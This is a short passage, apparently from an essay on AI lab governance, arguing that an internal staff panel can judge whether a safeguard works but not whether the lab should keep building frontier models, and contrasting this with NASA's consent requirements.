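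Some employees would reject even a good procedure. A panel of Anthropic's staff can judge whether a safeguard works, but it can hardly rule that Anthropic should stop building frontier models. NASA requires formal consent from people who would personally face a safety risk, but an AI lab can't get it from everyone its models might harm. Researchers who think the public should decide won't accept a company panel as a substitute.
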